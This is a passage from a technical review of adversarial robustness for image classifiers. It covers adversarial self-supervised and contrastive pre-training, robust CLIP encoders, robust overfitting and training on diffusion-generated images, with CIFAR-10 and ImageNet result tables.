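Robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Neither 100-step PGD nor a gradient-free attack reduced robust accuracy further than 20-step PGD did. The gain on top of TRADES was only 1.22 points. TRADES alone was already about 6.6 points above plain adversarial training, so the two improvements seem to overlap.

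This experiment added no images, and every training image had a label. It shows that training on a second task can increase robustness with the same data, but not that unlabelled data can replace labelled data.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) instead used many more labels. They first trained a network adversarially on ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with each image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the data. Robust accuracy reached 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 24.3% to 33.5%. Standard accuracy barely changed on either dataset.

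The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about twice what rotation prediction added, although the two experiments used different networks. The gain hardly depended on the particular ImageNet classes. When the researchers removed the 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, a smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy. The images plausibly mattered more than their labels, but the experiment couldn't establish this because every pre-training image still had a label.

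### Pre-training on puzzles

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, removed the labels from pre-training and used three puzzles as training tasks. These were rotation prediction; Jigsaw, in which the network works out how the pieces of a picture have been shuffled; and Selfie, in which it chooses the right piece for a gap. In this kind of pre-training, the adversary perturbs the picture to raise the loss on the puzzle, so it doesn't need a class label.

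Afterwards they kept the early layers, added new ones and trained on the CIFAR-10 labels, a step known as fine-tuning. They either updated the whole network or froze the pre-trained layers and updated only the new ones. The robust accuracies were:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning with labels | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, whole network | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
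| Ordinary | Adversarial, whole network | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, whole network | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, new layers only | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, new layers only | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, whole network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last row shows how easily a network loses robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network removed everything that adversarial pre-training had achieved. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, it made little difference whether the pre-training had included an adversary. Adversarial pre-training was slightly better with Selfie and slightly worse with the other two puzzles. Pre-training on images with random noise gave similar results again, between 50.2% and 51.3%. (The Jigsaw figures for noise are identical to those for ordinary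 pre-training, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning and that pre-training mainly speeds up the fine-tuning. Their best network needed 50 passes through the data, compared with 99 when trained from scratch. They also report 54.64%, but that figure comes from averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned networks.

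The number of unlabelled images used for pre-training had little effect. Chen and colleagues pre-trained on 30,000, 50,000 and 150,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and robust accuracy after full fine-tuning was 49.64%, 49.66% and 50.61%, respectively. They expect larger collections, which need no labels, to raise accuracy further, but this fivefold increase added only about one percentage point.

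Pre-training and an auxiliary task also seem to provide much the same benefit. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) compares several ways of combining self-supervision with adversarial training. Starting from pre-trained weights helped, but then adding a self-supervised loss during adversarial training did not help further.

### Contrastive learning with an adversary

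A network can solve puzzles such as Jigsaw without learning much about what a picture shows. Contrastive learning uses a more general task, recognising that two altered copies of a picture come from the same original. This is close to what robustness requires, which is giving similar outputs for inputs that differ in unimportant ways.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, added an adversary to this task and called the method robust contrastive learning (RoCL). Training repeats three steps:

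1. A program crops, flips and recolours an image at random, twice. The results are two views of the same image. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, its representation.
2. PGD perturbs the first view, within the ε-ball around it, so that its representation moves away from that of the second view and towards those of other images.
3. The researchers update the weights so that the representations of both views and the perturbed view move together, and away from those of other images.

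The loss in steps 2 and 3 measures how well the network can pick out the matching view. Write $z$ for the representation of the first view, $z'$ for that of the second and $z_k$ for those of the other images. The basic loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z')/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z')/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(z,z_k)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.5 and there is one other image. If the similarity is 0.9 to the matching view and 0.1 to the other image, the loss is about 0.18. If the attack changes these similarities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to about 1.17, and the network now takes the perturbed view for a copy of the other image. The identity of the image has taken the place of the class label in the attack.

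*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of adding adversarial perturbations to contrastive pre-training. Training only on pairs in which both views were perturbed left standard accuracy lower than with no pre-training. The best version, a form of adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), uses one contrastive loss for two clean views and another for two perturbed views.

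The two pairs share nearly all their weights, but each has its own batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network according to their average and spread. Clean and perturbed images produce very different averages and spreads. Robust accuracy after fine-tuning was 52.82% with separate normalisation and 40.10% with shared normalisation.

### What the labels train afterwards

A contrastive network can't name any classes, so both groups trained a classifier on top of it with the CIFAR-10 labels. In linear evaluation, the pre-trained network stays frozen and the labels train only one final layer, which takes weighted sums of the representation. In full fine-tuning, the labels train every weight, as they do in ordinary adversarial training. These results are for ResNet-18, a fairly small network:

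| What the labels train | RoCL, standard | RoCL, robust | ACL, standard | ACL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer, no adversary | 83.71% | 40.27% | 79.76% | 30.31% |
| Final layer, adversarially | 80.43% | 47.69% | 74.22% | 44.22% |
| Whole network, adversarially | 80.26% | 40.77% | 82.19% | 52.82% |
| Whole network, adversarially, no pre-training | 81.63% | 44.50% | 79.90% | 49.36% |

The RoCL figures in the last two rows use plain adversarial training and the ACL figures use TRADES, so the two are not directly comparable.

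The first row is the clearest evidence that a network can become robust without class labels. The labelled training was not adversarial, so all the robustness comes from pre-training. Both groups gained a lot of robustness by training the final layer adversarially, although this again uses labels to construct attacks.

Kim and colleagues emphasise that RoCL with an adversarially trained final layer beats supervised adversarial training, by 47.69% to 44.50%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, RoCL reached only 45.33%, behind plain adversarial training at 46.76% and TRADES at 53.49%. Kim and colleagues also report that RoCL is more robust than supervised training to ℓ2 attacks, which neither method was trained on. RoCL was ahead at a budget of 0.5, by 63.82% to 59.26%, but adversarial training was ahead at 0.25, by 72.26% to 66.39%. RoCL lost only 2.6 points when the budget doubled, so the attack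 at the larger budget may not have found the worst perturbations.

Full fine-tuning gave contradictory results. ACL pre-training raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 3.46 points on ResNet-18, but by only 1.26 points on a much larger network, from 55.46% to 56.72%. RoCL pre-training lowered robust accuracy on ResNet-18 with both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Robust accuracy rose, to 49.66%, only when Kim and colleagues kept the contrastive loss during fine-tuning. This conflicts with the 2021 finding that a self-supervised loss adds nothing after pre-training.

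ACL saved a lot of training time. Jiang and colleagues' network reached 47.38% robust accuracy after one pass of fine-tuning, whereas a randomly initialised network needed 74 more passes.

### Strong augmentation and forgotten robustness

Contrastive learning works best with drastic data augmentation. If the random crops and colour changes that produce the two views are too mild, the network can match the views by a superficial cue such as overall colour. Adversarial training seems to suffer from drastic augmentation. When Kim and colleagues applied RoCL's augmentations to ordinary TRADES, robust accuracy on ResNet-18 dropped from 48.01% to 42.71%, and standard accuracy fell too.

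*Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) attributes the conflict to a gap between the training and test distributions. Robustness already transfers poorly from training to test images, and strong augmentation widens the gap by making the training images look less like the unaltered test images. Weak augmentation narrows the gap but produces poorer representations, so no fixed strength gives both a small gap and good representations.

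The paper's method, DynACL, therefore changes the augmentation strength during training. It starts with strong augmentation and gives most weight to the contrastive loss on clean views, so that the network first learns useful representations. It then weakens the augmentation in stages and shifts weight towards the loss on perturbed views.

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) identifies another difficulty, the change of task. Pre-training teaches a network to tell individual images apart, while fine-tuning teaches it to group them into classes, and the network easily loses its robustness in between. Its method, AdvCL, makes pre-training more like fine-tuning by grouping the training images by the similarity of their features and treating each group as a class. The group numbers are also pseudo-labels, but they require no human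 labels. AdvCL also adds a view that contains only the high-frequency part of the image, meaning its edges and fine texture. It did better than earlier self-supervised methods on three datasets, with both linear evaluation and full fine-tuning.

### Few labels and many images

Self-supervision should be most useful when labels are too scarce to train a good pseudo-labelling network. Jiang and colleagues tested this by combining the two approaches. They pre-trained with ACL on all the CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuned a copy on the few labelled ones to produce pseudo-labels, and then trained adversarially on everything, again starting from the ACL weights. They compared this with UAT++, the combination of fixed and online targets from 2019:

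| Labels available | UAT++, standard | UAT++, robust | With ACL, standard | With ACL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79% | 50.43% | 76.66% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 41.88% | 30.46% | 75.66% | 50.67% |

Pre-training raised robust accuracy by 20 points with 1% of the labels (500 labels), but hardly changed it with 10%. The pseudo-labels account for much of the difference. With 500 labels, a network trained from scratch pseudo-labelled only 37.67% of the training images correctly, compared with 86.73% for the network that started from ACL. Ordinary contrastive pre-training might have produced equally good pseudo-labels, since these only have to be right on clean images, but the comparison doesn't include it.

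*Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced BYORL, which doesn't use pseudo-labels. It adds an adversary to BYOL, a self-supervised method that doesn't compare an image with other images. BYOL uses two copies of a network and two views of each image. One copy takes the first view and predicts the other copy's representation of the second view. The other copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the first copy's weights, which helps to stop both from giving the same output for every image. BYORL first uses PGD to perturb the first view to make the prediction as poor as possible, then updates the weights to improve the prediction on the perturbed view.

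Gowal and colleagues froze the self-supervised network and trained a linear layer on it. With 500 labels, it reached 65.43% robust accuracy for an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), compared with 69.24% for the best published network that used every label and no additional images. Adding the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from Tiny Images raised robust accuracy with 500 labels to 75.50%, above the previous record of 72.91%. Using all 50,000 labels added only about two more points, for 77.61%.

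They also trained networks of the same architecture with fixed pseudo-labels (UAT-FT) and gave both methods the same number of labels. BYORL with 1% of the labels did at least as well as pseudo-labelling with 10 to 20%. When both had very few labels, BYORL was up to twice as accurate. With most of the labels, pseudo-labelling was a few points better for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. BYORL's accuracy stopped rising at about 5% of the labels, probably because a single linear layer learns little from further examples.

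Three details weaken the claim that 500 labels are enough:

- Carmon and colleagues had trained their selection network on all 50,000 labels, so the result with additional images depends on those labels indirectly.
- Gowal and colleagues used another 1,024 labelled images to decide when to stop training. They note that BYORL's linear layer hardly needs this, but that adversarial training with pseudo-labels does.
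- The pseudo-labels came from a network trained from scratch on the few available labels. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that a network with self-supervised pre-training would have supplied much better ones, so the comparison favours BYORL.

Gowal and colleagues used a stronger evaluation than the other papers, combining parts of AutoAttack with MultiTargeted. When they pre-trained with only five PGD steps, the network reached 85.26% standard accuracy but only 1.05% robust accuracy. With 40 steps, robust accuracy was 43.41%. They conclude that adversarial self-supervision needs stronger attacks during training than supervised adversarial training does. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained with five steps and tested mainly with PGD, so a stronger attack might lower their linear-evaluation results.

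BYORL also worked on full-size ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 45.44% with all the labels, 41.58% with 10% of them and 31.57% with 1%. The best supervised result at the time was 47.00%. The number of labels mattered more than on CIFAR-10, which is unsurprising given ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Ordinary self-supervised pre-training

Pre-training without an adversary gives no useful robustness by itself. Kim and colleagues measured 0.63% robust accuracy for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, with a linear layer on top. Gowal and colleagues measured 0.00% for ordinary BYOL under the ℓ2 attack, and 0.05% after training the linear layer adversarially. Adversarially training only the final layer therefore can't make up for a representation that is not robust. Contrastive training makes a network stable under random crops and colour changes, but an adversary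 searches for the most damaging change, which the network was never trained to withstand.

The evidence is less clear on whether ordinary pre-training is a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found gains of 3.2 to 3.7 points with their three puzzles, but Jiang and colleagues found a gain of only 0.6 points with SimCLR. The choice of task doesn't fully explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues also gained 0.5 points from adversarial Selfie pre-training, compared with 3.8 for Chen and colleagues.

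The two groups used different networks and losses, and they also chose their final networks differently. Chen and colleagues picked the version with the best standard accuracy, which came after 99 passes for the network without pre-training and after 45 to 60 for the pre-trained ones. Robust accuracy often falls late in adversarial training, so the network without pre-training may have lost some robustness by then, and part of the 3-point gain may come from stopping the pre-trained networks earlier. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing versions based on robust accuracy on held-out images.

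Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika similarly found in their ImageNet experiments that supervised pre-training without an adversary did not provide substantial robustness.

### Robust image encoders without labels

More recent work starts from a large pretrained network, such as CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar representations, called embeddings. It can classify pictures without further training by comparing a picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Systems such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model that answers questions about pictures, so an adversary who can fool the encoder can also manipulate the answers.

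The first method for making this encoder robust, TeCoA, needs labels. It perturbs ImageNet pictures so that CLIP confuses their classes, and then trains the encoder to classify them correctly. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduces FARE, which needs only the pictures. Write $\phi_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ for the copy in training. FARE solves

$$\min_\phi \sum_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

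The attack searches for the perturbation δ that moves the new encoder's embedding of a picture furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture, and training reduces that distance. Since δ = 0 is allowed, the new encoder must also keep its embeddings of clean pictures close to the original ones. A language model built for the original encoder can therefore use the new one without retraining. With an encoder trained at a budget of 4/255, LLaVA resisted the attack and still gave good answers.

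FARE is more like pseudo-labelling than like RoCL or BYORL, because a non-robust network supplies a fixed target for each image. The target is an embedding instead of a class, so it isn't tied to one list of classes. FARE needs no new labels, but it still relies on human supervision because CLIP, which produces the embeddings, was trained on captions.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a remedy for TeCoA's tendency to overfit to its training classes. Its own method, QT-AFT, brings language back into the fine-tuning by using high-quality text as guidance. The aim is to make CLIP more robust when it classifies images without task-specific training.

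## Overfitting and generated training images

Between 2020 and 2023, images from generative models largely replaced collected images as extra training data for robust classifiers. Over the same period, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 60% to about 71%. The generative models behind these results had learned from the same 50,000 labelled images as the classifiers, so it is not obvious what shortage the extra data made up for. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under AutoAttack alone or combined with MultiTargeted.

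### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training of large networks, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, so people train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training instead lowers robust test accuracy. Their network's accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after 100 passes through the data, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept decreasing. They call this robust overfitting, and also saw it on SVHN (61.0% to 54.4%), on CIFAR-100 (28.1% to 21.4%) and on ImageNet, where robust accuracy for a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

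The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training. Rice and colleagues found that a thousand held-out images were enough. The version of a small network they chose this way reached 53.1%, against 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress since 2017. The published TRADES result of 56.6% came from a network saved before training ended, and robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran the same code to the end. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack. TRADES did keep a small advantage in a later comparison that used stronger attacks and stopped both methods early. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues,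 2020) reports 51.9% for TRADES and 50.8% for plain adversarial training.

Part of the 50-point generalisation gap that Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018 therefore probably came from training too long. Early stopping only preserves the best robust accuracy reached during training. To raise that accuracy, Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation: Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. None of these improved much on early stopping. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted.

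The one exception was the set of 500,000 pseudo-labelled Tiny Images that Carmon and colleagues had published. With these images and early stopping, robust accuracy reached 59.8%, about 6.5 points higher than without them. This figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest test-set value from a run whose robust accuracy still varied by several points from one pass to the next.

Robust overfitting is avoidable in principle. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that a large enough network can fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and still have a low robust test error, under conditions on data quality, class separation and perturbation size. They also conclude that some robust generalisation gap is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that adversarial training would find them.

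### Collected images in larger networks

Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to see how much careful tuning could improve adversarial training. Their largest network has 70 layers and 267 million weights, compared with 36 million for the 28-layer network that many papers use. They combined it with the TRADES loss, a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from training as the final network's weights.

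The 70-layer network reached 57.20% robust accuracy with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.88% with 500,000 added Tiny Images. The previous records were 53.74% without extra images and 59.53% with them, so the gain from extra images grew from 5.8 to 8.7 points as training methods improved. On CIFAR-100, extra images raised robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%.

Adding more images did not always improve robustness. In tests with the 28-layer network, Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 57.3% with 200,000 added images, 59.1% with 500,000 and 58.9% with a million. The difference between the last two figures is within the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.25 points. The larger sets contain images that the selecting classifier scored lower, which are less likely to show one of the ten classes. Giving the added images 70% of each batch instead of half raised robust accuracy by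 about one point.

In 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) gives the withdrawal as one reason to look for a substitute.

### Training on generated images

The method is robust self-training with a generative model in place of the image collection:

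1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled training set.
2. Draw a large number of images from the generative model and let the classifier label them. Some researchers also discard the images on which the classifier is least confident.
3. Train a robust classifier on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed ratio.

Write α for the share of real images in each batch, $\hat D$ for the distribution of generated images and $\hat y(x)$ for the label that the ordinary classifier assigns. The training loss is then

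$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',\hat y(x))\Big].$$

With α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. In practice, researchers usually replace the loss inside the brackets with TRADES.

The ratio determines how often the network trains on each image. Researchers count one pass as 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set. With α = 0.3, each pass contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 passes, the network trains on each real image 120 times instead of 400, and on each generated image 14 times if there are a million of them. Training the classifier takes the same computing time.

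### Which generators help

Gowal and colleagues compared five sources of images, each fitted only to the CIFAR-10 training set. The simplest is a normal distribution fitted to the 5,000 training images of each class, which produces coloured blurs. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

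The table gives the robust accuracy of the 28-layer network with a million images from each source, mixed in the best ratio for that source. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the features a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images, and lower values mean a closer match.

| Source of the added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
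| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the blurs added 0.93 points when they made up 20% of each batch. The baseline varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so this small gain is probably real. DDPM added 6.3 points, more than StyleGAN2 did, even though StyleGAN2 has the better FID.

Gowal and colleagues suggest that useful images must be both realistic and different from the training set. To measure this, they took 10,000 images from each source and checked whether each image's nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another image from the same source. For a perfect generator, each share would be about a third. For DDPM, the shares were 29%, 29% and 42%. For mixup, they were 90%, 4% and 6%, so blended images stay close to the training images they came from. Nearly all the blurs were closest to other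 blurs.

Gowal and colleagues also give idealised conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on real ones. The ordinary classifier must label every realistic image correctly, and the generator must not produce images that are adversarial to this classifier. If the robust network has unlimited capacity, the generator then only needs some chance of producing an image close to any given realistic one, even if most of its output is unrealistic. A network with limited capacity needs a generator that matches the true distribution, because learning from irrelevant images would use up capacity it needs for realistic ones. In practice the labels can be quite poor. When they used a classifier with only 74.5% standard accuracy to label the DDPM images, the 28-layer network still reached 58.15%.

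In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) also found that diffusion models helped more than generative adversarial networks and that FID did not predict which generator would help most. They derived a different measure from a theorem about how robustness carries over from generated to real images. A classifier's average robustness is the average distance from an input to the nearest point it misclassifies. The proof pairs each real image with a generated image of the same class. If the two images are a distance $d$ apart and the nearest misclassified point is a distance $r$ from the generated image, then that point is at most $r + d$ from the real one. The same argument works in the other direction, so the average robustness on real and generated images can differ by at most the average $d$. The pairing with the smallest average $d$ gives the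 tightest bound, and that average is called the conditional Wasserstein distance.

This distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues estimate closeness with a network trained to tell real images from generated ones while an adversary perturbs both. If its accuracy drops towards 50% at small perturbation budgets, the two distributions are close. Without the adversary, the test is useless because even a four-layer network could tell every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly. The measure correctly ranked the generators by how much they helped. The theorem is probably too loose to predict an accuracy, since two photographs of different cats usually lie much further apart in pixel values than any budget in these experiments.

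### Results from 2020 to 2023

These results are all for the same 70-layer architecture:

| Added images | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 500,000 Tiny Images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 2021 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| 1 million from DDPM, with CutMix | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
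| 1 million from EDM | 2023 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million from EDM | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The result with CutMix comes from Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another. Rebuffi and colleagues found that it prevents robust overfitting, and that weight averaging then works much better, because all the versions that go into the average are good. Without any generated images, this combination raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%, although earlier attempts to improve adversarial training through data augmentation had mostly failed. (The 63.58% for DDPM appears in both 2021 papers, but it is a single result, because Rebuffi and colleagues later split their paper in two and one half became the paper on generated data.)

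With a million DDPM images, the network recovered about three quarters of the gain from Tiny Images. With 100 million it slightly exceeded that gain, but it also trained for 2,000 passes instead of 400. Gains on other datasets ranged from 0.9 points on ImageNet to 5.1 on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but its generator was trained on all of ImageNet. Sehwag and colleagues report improvements of up to 7.5 points for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points in certified accuracy for ℓ2. Their 34-layer network reached 60.60% for ℓ∞, according to the comparison in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023).

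Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM's have an FID of 1.8, compared with about 3.3 for DDPM's. A 28-layer network trained for 400 passes with a million EDM images reached 63.35% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the 63.38% previously reached with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 passes. With 50 million EDM images, the 70-layer network was the first to exceed both 90% standard and 70% robust accuracy without an external dataset. Its robust accuracy was also higher than that of every network then on the RobustBench leaderboard that used external images, the best of which reached 66.58%.

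FID was a better guide here, where all the images came from one model. When Wang and colleagues ran EDM for only 5 denoising steps instead of 20, the FID rose to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell to about 57.8%. These images still improved robust accuracy more than BigGAN's did in the earlier comparison, even though BigGAN's FID was lower, at 13.8. This again shows that FID can be misleading for comparing different kinds of generators.

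Wang and colleagues also measured how robust overfitting changed with the number of generated images. They trained the 28-layer network for 400 passes each time:

| Generated images | Best pass | Robust accuracy at that pass | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
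| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Overfitting had almost disappeared at 200,000 generated images and was gone at 500,000. As the number of generated images grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, so the network was memorising less.

Beyond a million images the gains were small. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the short training must also have contributed. Each pass used 35,000 to 40,000 generated images, so 400 passes used at most 16 million, and the network in the last row was never trained on most of its 50 million. For a network of the same size trained with 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.8% after 400 passes to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, longer training only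 made the final network worse.

### A million images without new observations

A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can't supply new observations of cats or trucks. The Gaussian model of 2018 shows the consequence. In the example with a million coordinates, a learner with 16 labelled examples had a robust accuracy of about 1%. Suppose this learner uses its estimate $w$ of the class centre as a generator and draws a million new examples from normal distributions around $w$ and $-w$. Averaging these examples returns $w$ with additional noise of only 0.03 per coordinate. But $w$ already contains noise of about 7.5 per coordinate, which sampling from the generator can't remove, so robust accuracy stays at about 1%. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also applies to learners that train a generator first, because it holds for any algorithm that starts from the same examples.

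On CIFAR-10, by contrast, generated images raised the robust accuracy of the same architecture by 9 points in 2021 and 13 points in 2023. The 50,000 images therefore allowed higher accuracy than the 57% that adversarial training had reached, and part of the apparent data shortage came from how training used them. The success of CutMix with weight averaging supports this conclusion, since it involves no generator. So does another 2021 finding by Gowal and colleagues, that training on a million DDPM images alone gave better robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real images alone, even though DDPM was itself trained only on those real images.

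A plausible explanation is that a large network can memorise 50,000 images and the balls of perturbed images around them, but not millions of images that it sees only a few times each. With the larger set, it has to learn rules that also hold for new images. The benefits of augmentation and generated images overlap, which supports this explanation. CutMix added 2.9 points without generated images but only 0.6 with a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues found that, with a million EDM images, none of five more elaborate augmentation schemes beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

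Arguably, the generator does bring in information from outside the training set, in the form of assumptions about what images are like. Its designers chose an architecture and training task that suit images, guided by years of experience with CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. Schmidt and colleagues had named such prior knowledge as one way for an algorithm to avoid their lower bound, and their thresholding layer did this for MNIST. The table of generators partly supports this objection. All five sources drew on the same 50,000 images, but DDPM added almost seven times as much robust accuracy as the normal distributions, which assume very little about images.

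*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a robust classifier on generated images and also aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. Using both consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which adds evidence that diffusion models are useful for more than generating training images.

The objection changes the explanation of the gains more than the conclusion about the shortage. Either way, with better methods or better assumptions, 50,000 labelled images were enough to train a much more robust classifier than standard adversarial training had produced from them. New photographs still seem to matter, though. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 21.56% without generated images. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to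 23.40%, whereas adding a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The mixing ratios also differed, but the large difference suggests that the additional photographs used to train the second generator contributed far more than resampling the original ones.

Comparisons between generated and collected images on CIFAR-10 are less clear, because the best results come from different years and lengths of training. For the 28-layer network under roughly similar conditions, robust accuracy was 62.8% with 500,000 collected images from Tiny Images, 60.7% with a million images generated by DDPM and 63.4% with a million generated by EDM, a newer model. The EDM images did about as well as the collected ones, but nobody in these studies trained on collected images for as long as in the runs that set the records.

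### The labels behind generated images

The methods above use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels before robust training begins, although the generated images are unlabelled in the sense that nobody labels them by hand. Gowal and colleagues used DDPM as an unconditional generator, which learns from images without their classes, so they needed a classifier trained on the labels to assign pseudo-labels to the generated images. Wang and colleagues used a class-conditional EDM, which learned from labelled images and generates an image of whichever class the user requests, so the requested class serves as the label.

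Using class labels in the generator improved robust accuracy slightly. With 20 denoising steps, training on class-conditional EDM images gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.45% for unconditional images. Better image quality doesn't fully explain this difference. Class-conditional images generated in 10 steps had a worse FID than the 20-step unconditional images (2.48 against 1.96) but still gave a slightly higher robust accuracy, 62.81%.

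These experiments therefore show that robust accuracy can be improved without collecting more labels or images. They don't show how well the method would work with a few hundred or a few thousand labels, which was the question in the 2019 experiments. A generator trained on ImageNet classes, as in the TinyImageNet comparison, relies on more human labels than the classifier's training set contains.

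### Choosing and reducing generated images

Generating 50 million images to supplement 50,000 takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues call it inefficient. They already used a simple form of selection for their sets of a million images, generating five million and keeping the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Sehwag and colleagues instead kept the images that their adversarially trained discriminator was least able to distinguish from real ones, which worked better than choosing at random.

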